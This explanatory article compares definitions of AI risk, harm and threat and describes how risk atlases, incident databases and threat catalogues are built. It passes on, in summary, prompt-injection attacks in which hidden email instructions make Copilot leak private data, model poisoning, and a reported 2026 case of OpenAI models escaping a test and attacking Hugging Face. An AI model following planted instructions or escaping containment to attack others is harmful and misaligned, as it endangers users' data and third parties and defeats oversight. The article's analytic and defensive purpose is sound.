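# AI risk, AI harm and AI threat: what each term means and how catalogues of each are used

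## What risk, harm and threat mean, and what the catalogues record

AI risk, AI harm and AI threat are terms for the damage that artificial intelligence does or might do. They are used throughout AI governance, the laws, standards and company practices for keeping AI systems in check. Their meanings differ, though many writers use them as synonyms. An *AI risk* is anything that could go wrong in the design, training or deployment of an AI system, whether or not it has happened. An *AI harm* is damage to people, property, institutions or the environment that an AI system has caused or nearly caused. An *AI threat* is the deliberate use of an AI system to do damage, or an attack on an AI system.

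These meanings are a working convention. Regulators and standards bodies define the same words differently, and engineers had their own meanings for them before they were applied to AI. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) distinguished hazard, risk and threat in a similar way and observed that writers on AI often use them interchangeably. However, Khlaaf uses "threat" mainly in its computer security sense, for events that could expose a system's secrets, corrupt its workings or take it offline. The working definition is broader and also covers a fraudster who uses an AI system against someone else without tampering with the system.

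Confusing the words causes practical problems, according to Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*. Pownall founded AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents involving AI and algorithms, and work on it had included reviewing other people's taxonomies (the sets of categories by which a catalogue sorts its entries). A Microsoft taxonomy listed "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing safeguard hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. A Google DeepMind paper on language models used "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. These examples show real confusion between the terms. Pownall and Kanayama also suspect a motive, since a company that talks about risks can treat damage it has already done as speculation, but they give little evidence for it. Their own definition of risks, as negative impacts that "will occur", is odd because a risk may never come to anything.

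### Two cases

Suppose an office worker's AI assistant can read the worker's mail and files. A stranger emails the worker hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and sends private data to the stranger. Researchers at the security group Aim Labs built a working version of this attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft fixed the flaw before it became public and reported no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

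A company's hiring tool trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men, can learn to mark women down even if nobody intends it. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that Amazon had built such a tool and abandoned it.

### Whether it happened, and whether anyone meant it

Both cases are risks, but only the email attack is a threat, and only the hiring tool belongs among recorded harms. The terms overlap because harm depends on whether something happened and threat depends on whether someone intended it, while risk applies regardless of either.

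The table below gives one example of each combination. The two actual examples come from *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study drew on more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that a nonprofit maintains.

| | Malicious | Not malicious |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible** | A stranger's email could make an office assistant leak private data. | A chatbot could invent a fact that its user then relies on. |
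| **Actual** | In 2023, users of the forum 4chan made hateful voice impersonations of celebrities with ElevenLabs' speech software. | An algorithm in Arkansas miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of the disabled people on a state programme. |

Risk covers the whole table, harm covers the bottom row, and threat covers the left-hand column. The 4chan impersonations fall in the bottom-left cell, so they are a risk, a harm and a threat at once. The hiring tool belongs with the Arkansas algorithm, although it is unclear how many women lost a job because of it. The word "allegedly" appears in the database entry, and Amazon reportedly maintains that recruiters never relied on the tool alone.

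The large catalogues of AI risks include both deliberate and unintentional harm. *The AI risk repository* (2024), an MIT project, gathered risks from existing frameworks and recorded whether each source presented the risk as intentional. Sources presented 85% of the entries on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm as intentional, compared with 2% of those on unfair discrimination, where 78% were unintentional and the rest unclear or unstated. These percentages measure how sources described the risks, not how often people discriminate on purpose. On the project's website, MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* puts disinformation, fraud and cyberattacks in a domain for malicious actors, one of seven domains of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, which arise from widespread use across society,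 and notes that a risk may fall into several groups.

Even if risk includes threat, there is a good practical reason to separate the malicious cases. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written as a basis for audits of AI systems, points out that threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. A tester can learn a lot about ordinary faults from ordinary use, but someone modelling threats has to work out what an opponent would try, and what they would try next if that were blocked. Hoffmann makes the related point that security measures may reduce misuse and attacks but do not help when a system works as intended in a setting where it does damage.

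Harms do not divide neatly into intentional and unintentional. Hoffmann sorts deliberate harm into systems built to do harm, misuse of systems built for something else, and attacks on the systems themselves. Unintentional harm covers failures of the AI, failures of the people supervising it, and the side effects of using a working system in the wrong place. Hoffmann also calls intent a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. That rule is sensible for someone who cannot see inside a company, but it probably understates the share of harms that are malicious. Some deliberate harms also have no attacker in the usual sense. Hoffmann's examples include online marketplaces accused of rigging their search results to favour their own brands.

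It can also be hard to separate possible harm from actual harm. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers. (A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that an AI system will read.) In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar methods, together named ReLeak, which are "zero-click" because the victim need not click on anything. The phishing emails show that attackers are trying such methods in practice, but not that anyone lost data, so on this evidence the emails are a threat and not yet a harm.

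### Hazard, near miss, incident, vulnerability, flaw

A *hazard* is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites the international guide behind many product-safety standards, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The OECD, whose definitions many AI regulators borrow, gives the example of a chemical plant in *Name it to tame it*. The risk from an explosion is greater if the plant stands in a crowded district, although the hazard is the same.

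In Khlaaf's AI example, the hazard is a language model that produces biased text in ways that hurt some groups more than others. To turn that into a risk, Khlaaf rates its severity as "critical", because the text could contribute to injuries to several people, and its likelihood as "occasional", which means between one in a thousand and one in ten. The working definition of AI risk requires neither rating. This makes it looser than an engineer would like, but people can list a problem before anyone has a usable estimate of its likelihood.

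A *near miss* is an event that would have caused harm but for chance or outside intervention. If driver-assistance software steers towards oncoming traffic and the driver grabs the wheel in time, that is a near miss. The software's tendency to steer that way was already a hazard. Counting near misses under "harm" stretches the word, since by definition no harm occurred, but the reason to count them is that they are actual events that investigators can study. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that older high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

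An *incident* is a specific event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, though some catalogues also count near misses. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes news stories that the AI Incident Database could not accept as incidents. One was about an AI "prosecutor" under development in China that had not yet harmed anyone. Another warned that deepfakes endanger online relationships but identified no particular victim. In a third, researchers had shown that small changes to a street sign could fool image-recognition software, but nobody had exploited the weakness. The editors created a separate class, "issues", for such reports.

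Some harms never become incidents. Hoffmann mentions AI's energy use, the effect on education when students rely on AI too much, and the possible effects of AI companions on human relationships. These could all be serious, but they build up gradually and seldom have a date or an identifiable victim.

A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to break its security, though this term is also used loosely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines both hazards and vulnerabilities as conditions that may lead to an incident. The difference it gives is that safety engineers say "hazard", while security people say "vulnerability" when they talk about software. For most purposes it is clearer to keep "vulnerability" for cases with a product and a possible attacker.

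*Flaw* is the broadest term for a reportable fault in an AI system. As Longpre and colleagues describe it, a flaw need not involve malice or have hurt anyone yet. The fault in Copilot was both a flaw and a vulnerability. The hiring tool's bias was a flaw, but it could do damage without anyone breaking into the system, and a security team would have had no obvious reason to look for it.

### What counts as one entry

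Four kinds of catalogue record AI risks, harms and threats, and they are quickest to tell apart by what counts as a single entry in each.

A *risk atlas* lists types of problem. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), for example, has a page on hallucination, the tendency of AI models to produce false or unfounded statements. The page describes the problem as it occurs in any model, explains why it matters and points to the nearest equivalents in other lists, such as "confabulation" in the framework of the US standards institute NIST. MIT's repository is much larger, with 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026).

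An *incident catalogue* collects events. Incident 37 in the AI Incident Database, for example, concerns Amazon's hiring tool. The entry gives a date, a short account of what reportedly happened, the name of the company, the people harmed (women who applied to Amazon) and links to 34 press reports. It also has labels from several taxonomies. Software assigned one set of these labels, which classifies the case as unfair discrimination and as unintentional.

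Each entry in a *threat catalogue* describes an attacker's method. The best-known example for AI is MITRE ATLAS, which the American nonprofit MITRE modelled on its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the contents of ATLAS as the tactics, techniques and procedures that attackers use. One technique is to poison a model, which means tampering with it or its training data so that it misbehaves later. The catalogue describes each method once, even though the same method can work against many products.

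A *vulnerability database* registers weaknesses in named products. Security teams used these databases long before AI governance existed, and the most familiar is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) is the record for the Copilot fault. It names the vendor and the product and summarises the fault in one sentence, which is that an unauthorised attacker could get Copilot to disclose information over a network. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" in the record's field for known exploitation.

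A catalogue's name does not always accurately describe its contents. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts reports of ethical and performance problems as well as security problems. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce an AVID report about a language model whose assessment of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" changed depending on the country. This flaw involves no attacker or security breach.

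Totals from risk catalogues and incident catalogues cannot be compared, because their entries are different kinds of thing. Krawczyk and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports, by March 2026. MIT lists 1,725 risks, but the two totals do not show that most risks have come true, since a single type of risk, such as unfair discrimination, can account for many incidents while another has none. Totals within one incident catalogue also need careful interpretation. Hoffmann points out that one entry in the database may stand for several instances of harm, sometimes because journalists had already combined related events into a single story. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether a failure that keeps recurring is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model that reaches people through many separate deployments.

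## Where the definitions disagree

Two catalogues of the same events can have different totals because their editors define the terms differently. The definitions differ mainly on whether a risk must include a likelihood, whether a near miss counts as a harm, and whether a threat requires someone who intends to do damage.

### Does a risk need a likelihood?

The working definition of AI risk does not require a likelihood, but the definition in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper (Perset and Aranda, 2024), also calls risk a function of probability and severity. A few pages later, however, it uses the looser meaning when it classes "AI-related risks" that could lead to incidents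 as hazards, which only have to be plausible in the OECD's scheme.

ISO 31000, the international standards body's general guidelines on risk, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", without mentioning harm or likelihood. According to the accompanying notes, which the EU's railway agency (ERA) reproduces in its glossary entry *Risk*, the effect can be good or bad, and people usually express a risk in terms of its sources, the possible events, their consequences and their likelihood. ISO wrote the guidelines for risks that organisations face, so the objectives are normally the organisation's own. ISO has marked the standard for revision, so the wording may change.

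A case can fit one definition of risk much better than another. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for assessing AI risks in India, describes a hypothetical farming tool that benefits large-scale farmers but leaves smallholders behind because of poor connectivity. The case fits the EU definition poorly if the smallholders are no worse off than before, because it is hard to point to a harm, though a lawyer might argue that unequal access to a public service is a harm in itself. Under ISO's definition, it is clearly a risk if the agency behind the tool set out to help smallholders. *ASTRA* counts it as a risk for much the same reason, because the tool fails in its public purpose. Conversely, a hiring tool that discriminates is a risk under the EU definition whatever the employer thinks, but it is a risk under ISO's only if discrimination, or being caught at it, affects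 something the employer is trying to achieve.

The best argument for including likelihood is that it lets people compare problems. Suppose a benefits office runs a chatbot with two faults. In one conversation in 100, the chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, and the wasted trip costs the person £5. In one conversation in 10,000, it tells someone who qualifies for a payment that they do not, which costs them £2,000. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the average loss per conversation:

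- Wrong opening hours: 1/100 × £5 = £0.05
- Wrong advice on eligibility: 1/10,000 × £2,000 = £0.20

The eligibility error is a hundred times rarer, but its risk is four times as large. If a list named both faults without numbers, the office could not tell which to fix first.

Suppose the office knows only that the eligibility error occurs somewhere between once in 100,000 conversations and once in 1,000. The average loss is then between 2p and £2. The opening hours are the bigger problem at the low end, but the eligibility error is forty times worse at the high end. The order changes at one in 40,000. A range this wide is plausible, since the "occasional" category that Khlaaf uses for a biased language model also covers a hundredfold range.

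Multiplication is only one way to combine likelihood and impact. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 guide to information security for US federal agencies, also describes risk as typically a function of the two. But it prescribes no formula, and assessors may use ratings in words instead of numbers. An agency can therefore treat a rare catastrophe as worse than its average loss would suggest.

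The likelihood of harm from AI is often unknown. Aggarwal and colleagues contrast AI failures with car accidents, which people can reliably predict from past frequencies. They argue that AI failures are often rare surprises or behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, so people can classify the possible harms and assess their severity without knowing how probable they are.

Khlaaf gives a more technical reason. Hardware components fail at random, for example when radiation damages a part, and engineers can measure the average time to failure. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a particular cause keeps producing them until someone changes the design. How often they occur depends on how people use the system, and people use a general-purpose model in so many ways that nobody has defined the conditions under which it is supposed to work. Khlaaf considers it intractable to evaluate the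 risk of such a model as a whole, and recommends specifying the operating conditions first.

Malicious use adds another difficulty because attackers, unlike floods or faulty parts, react to safeguards. When they notice one, they may delay the attack or change their target to get around it, which NIST calls "threat shifting". An estimate made before a safeguard was added may therefore be wrong afterwards.

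A tester could still put 10,000 eligibility questions to the benefits chatbot and count the wrong answers, which would give the error rate on those questions. To estimate the likelihood of harm, the office would also need to know what real claimants ask and how many of them act on the answer without checking it. A new version of the model could also make the count obsolete.

Many lists of AI risks are, strictly speaking, lists of hazards. Aggarwal and colleagues define risk as likelihood times severity, but then define "AI safety risks" as hazards that emerge from design flaws. Their rule of thumb is that a problem belongs on the list if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it, regardless of how likely the problem is. Khlaaf criticises attempts to collect all the possible harms of AI models because such collections do not capture how probable the harms are or how they would arise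 in a particular system. This is a fair objection to treating a list as a finished assessment, but not to making one as a first step.

### Is a near miss a harm?

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so its editors can accept near misses. The OECD's definition requires an event that "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm, which may be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls anything that "could plausibly lead to" such an incident a hazard, and Perset and Aranda explicitly class near misses as hazards.

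Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has a third scheme. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) separates "harm events", in which harm definitely occurred, from "harm issues", in which harm did not occur but reasonably could have. A near miss is a harm issue in which the danger was imminent. The term "AI harm" covers both events and issues, so a near miss counts as an AI harm even though it is not a harm event.

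Their example is a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. The fault is the same every time, but its classification depends on who is crossing the road. The table adds the labels that would follow from the other two definitions.

| The car runs the red light and... | AI Incident Database | OECD | Hoffmann and Frase |
|---|---|---|---|
| hits a pedestrian | Incident | Incident | Harm event |
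| misses a pedestrian who jumps clear | Incident | Hazard | Harm issue, near miss |
| meets nobody at the junction | Probably not an incident | Hazard | Harm issue, not a near miss |

The working definition of AI harm includes the first two rows, so on this point it is closer to the database's definition than to the OECD's.

The OECD's approach has the advantage that an incident always involves actual injury or damage, as a reader who sees a count of incidents will probably assume. The counterargument is that the pedestrian's reflexes have no bearing on what is wrong with the car, and an engineer can learn as much from the second case as from the first. Hoffmann and Frase want both kinds of case recorded, but separately, because harm issues allow developers to fix a weakness before it hurts anyone, while harm events show how well existing safeguards work and may reveal harms that nobody had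 anticipated.

Some harm issues involve no close call. Hoffmann and Frase mention "snow-blindness" in autonomous vehicles, where bad weather degrades both the sensor data and the model's output, so the car has trouble detecting lanes and obstacles. Developers know about the problem and are working on it. It would be odd to leave it out of a safety record until a car hits someone because of it.

It is harder to say where a near miss begins, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Hoffmann and Frase's test is whether harm would have occurred but for randomness, luck or "atypical intervention". By this test, a driver who once has to grab the wheel has had a near miss. It is unclear whether the test covers a driver who corrects the same drift every morning, because that intervention has become typical, although the car is no safer. The same question arises for a clerk whose job is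 to check an AI system's decisions. Counting every error the clerk catches as a near miss could add thousands of entries to a catalogue, but if none are counted, the catalogue will not show that the system's safety depends on one person staying alert.

Harms that nobody can observe directly are even harder to classify. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Scottish football club that used an AI camera to follow the ball during broadcasts. In an October 2020 match, the camera kept following a referee's bald head instead. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might say that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress and therefore harm. When Hoffmann and Frase adapted their scheme to the AI Incident Database, they kept the distinction between events and issues for injuries, financial losses and physical damage, but dropped it for intangible harms such as discrimination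 and hate speech.

The OECD's definition is broader in one respect. It covers an "event, circumstance or series of events", wording that Perset and Aranda say they chose partly because small incidents can add up to a serious one. AIAAIC, the repository Pownall founded, accepts events that only potentially cause harm, but its definition, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, requires a "sudden" event. An algorithm that underpays disabled people by a small amount every month for years therefore fits the OECD's definition of an incident more easily than AIAAIC's. The case of the pedestrian who jumps clear fits AIAAIC's more easily, because the harm was only potential.

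In 2023, Hoffmann and Frase observed that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both showed a steep rise in incidents but had very different totals. They thought this was probably because the two sources interpret harm and collect reports differently. If so, the sources support each other on the direction of the trend, but neither total reliably measures how much harm AI does.

### Must a threat be malicious?

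The NIST guide defines a threat as "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact" an organisation, individuals or the country through an information system. A threat does not have to be malicious. The guide lists four types of threat source: hostile attacks, human errors, failures of equipment or software, and disasters or accidents beyond the organisation's control. The same server outage could result from an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut.

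*Invitation to Cybersecurity*, a university textbook, defines cybersecurity threats much more narrowly, as "always intentional" and involving attacks initiated by human beings. Floods and earthquakes can damage computers, but the textbook classes them as information technology threats instead. The administrator's mistake, which NIST counts as a threat, is therefore not a cybersecurity threat under the textbook's definition.

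NIST's own publications also define "threat" in different ways. NIST's glossary page *threat* collects more than twenty wordings from them. Most are close variants of the one above, but one defines a threat as "the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event occurring", which would make it one half of a risk calculation. A collection of critical infrastructure terms from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, quotes a similar definition from a European Commission glossary. The collection also includes the comment that "threat" and "hazard" are so similar that there may be no need to distinguish them.

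The definitions differ less in practice than they seem to, because NIST has other words for malice. Its guide reserves "attack" for malicious activity and "adversary" for a person, group, organisation or government that does damage or intends to. It also has separate templates for adversarial and non-adversarial risks, and assessors consider an adversary's capability, intent and choice of targets. Another NIST glossary page, *threat source*, includes a definition that lists "a malicious person with harmful intent" alongside natural disasters, technical failures and human error. People using NIST's vocabulary can make the same distinction as people using the working definition, but they have to say "adversarial threat" instead of "threat".

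"AI threat" is also ambiguous because it can mean an attack on an AI system or an attack made with one. The hidden instructions in an email to Copilot are an attack on an AI system. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) describes attacks made with AI. In a growing number of "swatting" cases in the United States, anonymous callers used synthetic voices to report bogus emergencies to the police, who then closed schools and hospitals or forced their way into innocent people's homes. Nobody had tampered with the speech software, which produced convincing speech as it was designed to.

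The two meanings call for different kinds of analysis. Khlaaf distinguishes security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. Threat modelling comes from security, so a team could thoroughly model the threats to a speech generator, including theft of the model and tampering with its training data, without considering a family whose door the police break down after a swatting call made with generated speech. Hutiri and colleagues point out that victims of swatting do not interact with the speech generator. They also find it unclear whether the deceived police officers are victims or among those responsible.

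Some attacks fit both meanings. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by Shibli and others, in which crafted prompts got language models to write realistic scam text messages. The attacker manipulates the model, then uses its output against someone else. A catalogue may cover only attacks on AI systems, so a reader interested in fraud should check its scope before concluding that fraud is rare.

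A more recent disagreement concerns attacks that no person intended. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew where the attack came from. The case fits NIST's broad definition of a threat, because unauthorised access with the potential for damage is enough. It fits the textbook's definition and the working definition badly, because no one was deliberately using the models to harm Hugging Face. An August 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, called it outdated to think of an "AI-powered attack" as a human using AI tools.

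Someone compiling a catalogue could treat the AI agent itself as the malicious party, but that requires a view on whether an AI system can have intentions. Recording the event as a harm and noting the methods separately is simpler and avoids that question. A company defending its servers has to block the same steps whether a person or an agent takes them. The drawback is that "threat" in the working sense no longer covers everything a security team has to defend against.

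### Does the confusion matter?

Pownall and Kanayama, writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argue that confusing risk with harm may lead to misguided legislation and to companies neglecting the harm they are already causing. One of their examples is the International AI Safety Report prepared for the 2025 Paris summit, which described an AIAAIC paper's proposed taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards, or things that might cause harm.

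Pownall and Kanayama both work with AIAAIC, and the description they criticise is of their own organisation's paper. That does not make them wrong, but the description is one reference in a long report, and they do not show that it led anyone to a bad decision. They also object to a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that lists "security breaches" as a harm, because a breach may lead to harm without being harmful in itself. This objection is debatable because the OECD counts violations of rights as harm, so a breach that exposes someone's medical records could qualify even if nobody misuses them. Pownall and Kanayama themselves blur another of the distinctions at issue when they describe a hazard as "a form of future threat".

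Much of their case is about priorities. They think that talk of superintelligent AI draws attention away from problems such as biased hiring software, and they ask legislators and journalists to separate speculative risks from present harms. Clearer terms might help people debate these priorities but would not settle the debate, because someone can use "risk" and "harm" correctly and still believe that future dangers deserve more money.

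A stronger reason to care about definitions is that laws depend on them. Sidhu and colleagues contrast definitions with taxonomies. Several taxonomies can coexist, and a catalogue can use more than one, because one may sort incidents by cause and another by the resulting harm. Inconsistent legal definitions cause problems because they determine what companies must do. Suppose a law requires a carmaker to report every incident. The definition it uses, the AI Incident Database's or the OECD's, would determine whether the carmaker has to report the case of the pedestrian who jumped clear.

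However, strict boundaries can exclude useful reports. A catalogue that accepted only completed harms would leave out the car that ran a red light at an empty junction and the snow-blindness that developers found in testing. This loss is serious because the field has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

Strict categories may also discourage people from reporting problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Many people who notice a problem will not know whether it is a hazard, a near miss or a harm, just as Hugging Face did not know at first whose system had attacked it. If a form makes them choose a category before they can describe what happened, some will probably not file a report.

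A catalogue can help reconcile the two sides by accepting a broad range of entries and labelling each one precisely. Hoffmann and Frase propose roughly this. Their framework covers both harm that occurred and harm that might have occurred, and labels each entry accordingly. Each organisation can adapt the categories but should publish its definitions, so that others can see where two sets of data are comparable. The approach relies on people applying the labels consistently, which is difficult for intangible harms, and on anyone who quotes a total checking whether it includes near misses.

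## How a risk atlas is built and used

People can build a risk atlas by collecting risks that others have named or by writing their own list. Researchers at MIT and several partner institutions collected risks named by others in the AI Risk Repository. IBM wrote its own list, the AI Risk Atlas, for organisations that use AI.

### The MIT repository

*The AI risk repository* is based on an April 2024 search of an index of academic papers and seven preprint servers for documents that mentioned AI together with a word like "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word like "risk" or "hazard". Follow-up searches and suggestions from experts brought the total to 17,288 records. Two people screened the titles and abstracts, using software that learned from their choices and moved promising records up the queue. They stopped once they had met several conditions, including that the last 50 records were all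 irrelevant, and left 9,343 records unread. This saves a lot of reading but can miss relevant documents. One paper that the team already considered essential was still thousands of places down the queue, and it came up only after they switched the software to a different model.

The team kept 43 documents. By December 2025 people had recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74. To qualify, a document had to propose a general classification of AI risks. The team left out documents that were not in English and those that covered a single industry or a single type of risk, so a detailed list of the risks of AI in medicine would not qualify.

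Five people then copied the risks into a database in the sources' own words. MIT links each risk to quotations and page numbers, so a reader can check what the source claimed. The team did not merge duplicates, so if ten frameworks mention privacy leaks, the database has at least ten entries on them. A framework's broad heading, such as "privacy risks", can also be an entry alongside the specific risks under it. The total of 1,725 risks is therefore closer to a count of mentions than of different problems.

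Similar risks come together only when the team sorts them, which it does twice, by cause and by domain. For each scheme, the team took a published taxonomy, tried it on a sample of risks, changed the categories where something did not fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. The causal taxonomy grew out of a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Coders answer three questions about each risk:

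- Who or what causes it? Coders chose an AI system for 42% of the risks and humans for 38%. The remaining 21% involve both or are unclear (the figures are rounded).
- Is it an expected result of pursuing some goal? If so, it counts as intentional. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%, and the sources do not specify the rest.
- Does it arise before or after deployment? The shares are 13% before and 62% after, with 25% covering both or unspecified.

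Using a language model to write fake news for political gain is a human, intentional, post-deployment risk. An AI system can also cause a risk intentionally, since "intentional" here means only that the result was expected. Coders can therefore classify cases like the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, whatever they think about machine intentions.

The domain taxonomy started from a 2022 list of language model risks, which had no suitable place for attacks on AI systems, safety failures or competition between developers. It now has seven domains and 24 subdomains, with names shortened here:

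| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses and attacks |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and manipulation |
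| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

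The categories overlap, so coders choose the best fit. AI-written disinformation, for instance, could go under misinformation or malicious actors. The paper describes the domains as sorting risks by their effects, but some of the subdomains are causes, such as a race between AI developers, which does no harm until one of them releases something unsafe.

The team could assign a cause to 1,480 of the 1,725 entries and a domain to 1,506. Most of the others gave too little information or were not really risks. One person coded each entry, discussing it with colleagues where necessary. The team has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way. This probably matters little for the large gap between pre-deployment and post-deployment risks, but relying on the four-point gap between AI and human causes would be unwise.

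The database also shows how incomplete most lists are. The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. Someone who uses one published list as a checklist will usually miss most of the risks that others have identified.

### IBM's atlas

IBM's atlas began as a white paper by the company's AI Ethics Board. *AI Risk Atlas* lists earlier research, real examples and experts as its sources, but does not describe a systematic search like MIT's. IBM wanted a shared vocabulary and a way to find risks that nobody yet knew how to measure.

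*AI Risk Atlas*, IBM's online list, groups risks by where they arise. Biased or poisoned data falls under training data, and prompt injection falls under inference, when someone runs the trained model. Hallucination is an output risk, and unclear legal responsibility is a non-technical one. In early 2025, the atlas also tagged each risk as traditional, amplified by generative AI or specific to generative AI. IBM has since added a group for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and take actions with little supervision. IBM describes some agentic risks as new, including unsupervised autonomy and attacks on the external resources that an agent uses.

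Each entry has a fixed set of fields. The one below, for toxic output, comes from IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, a guide for programmers:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Toxic output |
| Description | The model produces hateful, abusive, profane or obscene material, or bullies someone |
| Concern | The material can harm people who interact with the model |
| Where it arises | Output |
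| Group | Value alignment |
| Tag | Specific to generative AI |
| Related risks | Two close matches in NIST's list and looser ones elsewhere, including MIT's "exposure to toxic content" |
| Dates | Created March 2024, modified October 2025 |
| Detectors and actions | Empty |

One of the linked NIST entries includes 30 recommended actions, so the gap in the last row is smaller than it looks. There is no field for likelihood or severity.

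### Grouping by stage or by harm

A hospital that wanted to find everything about personal information in IBM's atlas would have to look in at least three places, because the atlas has separate entries for such information in training data, in prompts and in the model's output. Under MIT's domains, the obvious place to look would be loss of privacy.

IBM's split is convenient for the people building the system, who need different safeguards at each stage. They can remove names from the training data, warn staff about what they type, and filter the output. The split is less convenient for a privacy officer who has to show a regulator that patients' records are safe.

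*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, from an AI auditing firm, makes roughly this criticism. It treats IBM's groups as stages in a system's lifecycle, which suit development work but make it harder to match risks to legal requirements, because regulators organise by type of harm. That is only partly true. By Eticas's own mapping, the main EU rule on bias in high-risk systems is Article 10 of the AI Act, which is about data governance, so a team starting from IBM's training data group would find that rule easily enough.

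The two arrangements also overlap, since IBM's groups have subgroups such as privacy and fairness, and Eticas labels its risks by lifecycle stage. Software can sort the same entries either way, so the choice matters most for people who read the list in order or divide the work by its headings. Eticas accepts that no single arrangement suits everyone. It also describes frameworks organised by the source of a risk, as in China's official safety framework, and by ethical principle, as in the OECD's.

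A more serious criticism in the Eticas paper is that many atlases mix up harms, the ways they come about and their underlying causes. The MIT repository lists biased datasets, discriminatory outcomes and a lack of diversity in development teams at the same level. An auditor needs to keep these apart, because they would measure the outcome but recommend changing the team's make-up. Eticas therefore lists the harm as the risk and, under it, the "mechanisms" by which it shows up. For example, one mechanism for worse outcomes in protected groups is a design that excludes disabled people.

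Eticas splits a risk in two when testing it would need two different methods, and merges risks that auditors would always test together. This gives 70 risks in 10 categories. A typical audit covers 10 to 30 of them. Eticas also shortens the list by leaving out what it cannot test, such as copyright and patent questions. It has made only 32 of the 70 risks public and publishes the mechanisms for only a few worked examples, so outsiders cannot check most of the work.

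### From a description to a shortlist

An atlas lists what could go wrong with AI in general, but a team needs to know what could go wrong with its own system. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) argue that those risks depend mainly on how the model is used. (A foundation model is a large model that people can apply to many tasks.) A model whose summaries are occasionally false may be good enough for film reviews but dangerous for legal contracts. Hallucination may not matter at all when someone is brainstorming for a story.

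IBM has built tools to make the selection. Daly, Rooney and colleagues (2024), in *Usage Governance Advisor*, describe a prototype and follow a team that is planning a medical chatbot to assess patients' symptoms and give advice:

1. The team describes the chatbot in a few sentences.
2. A language model drafts answers to a compliance questionnaire and identifies the type of task, in this case generating text. The team checks the answers and corrects them.
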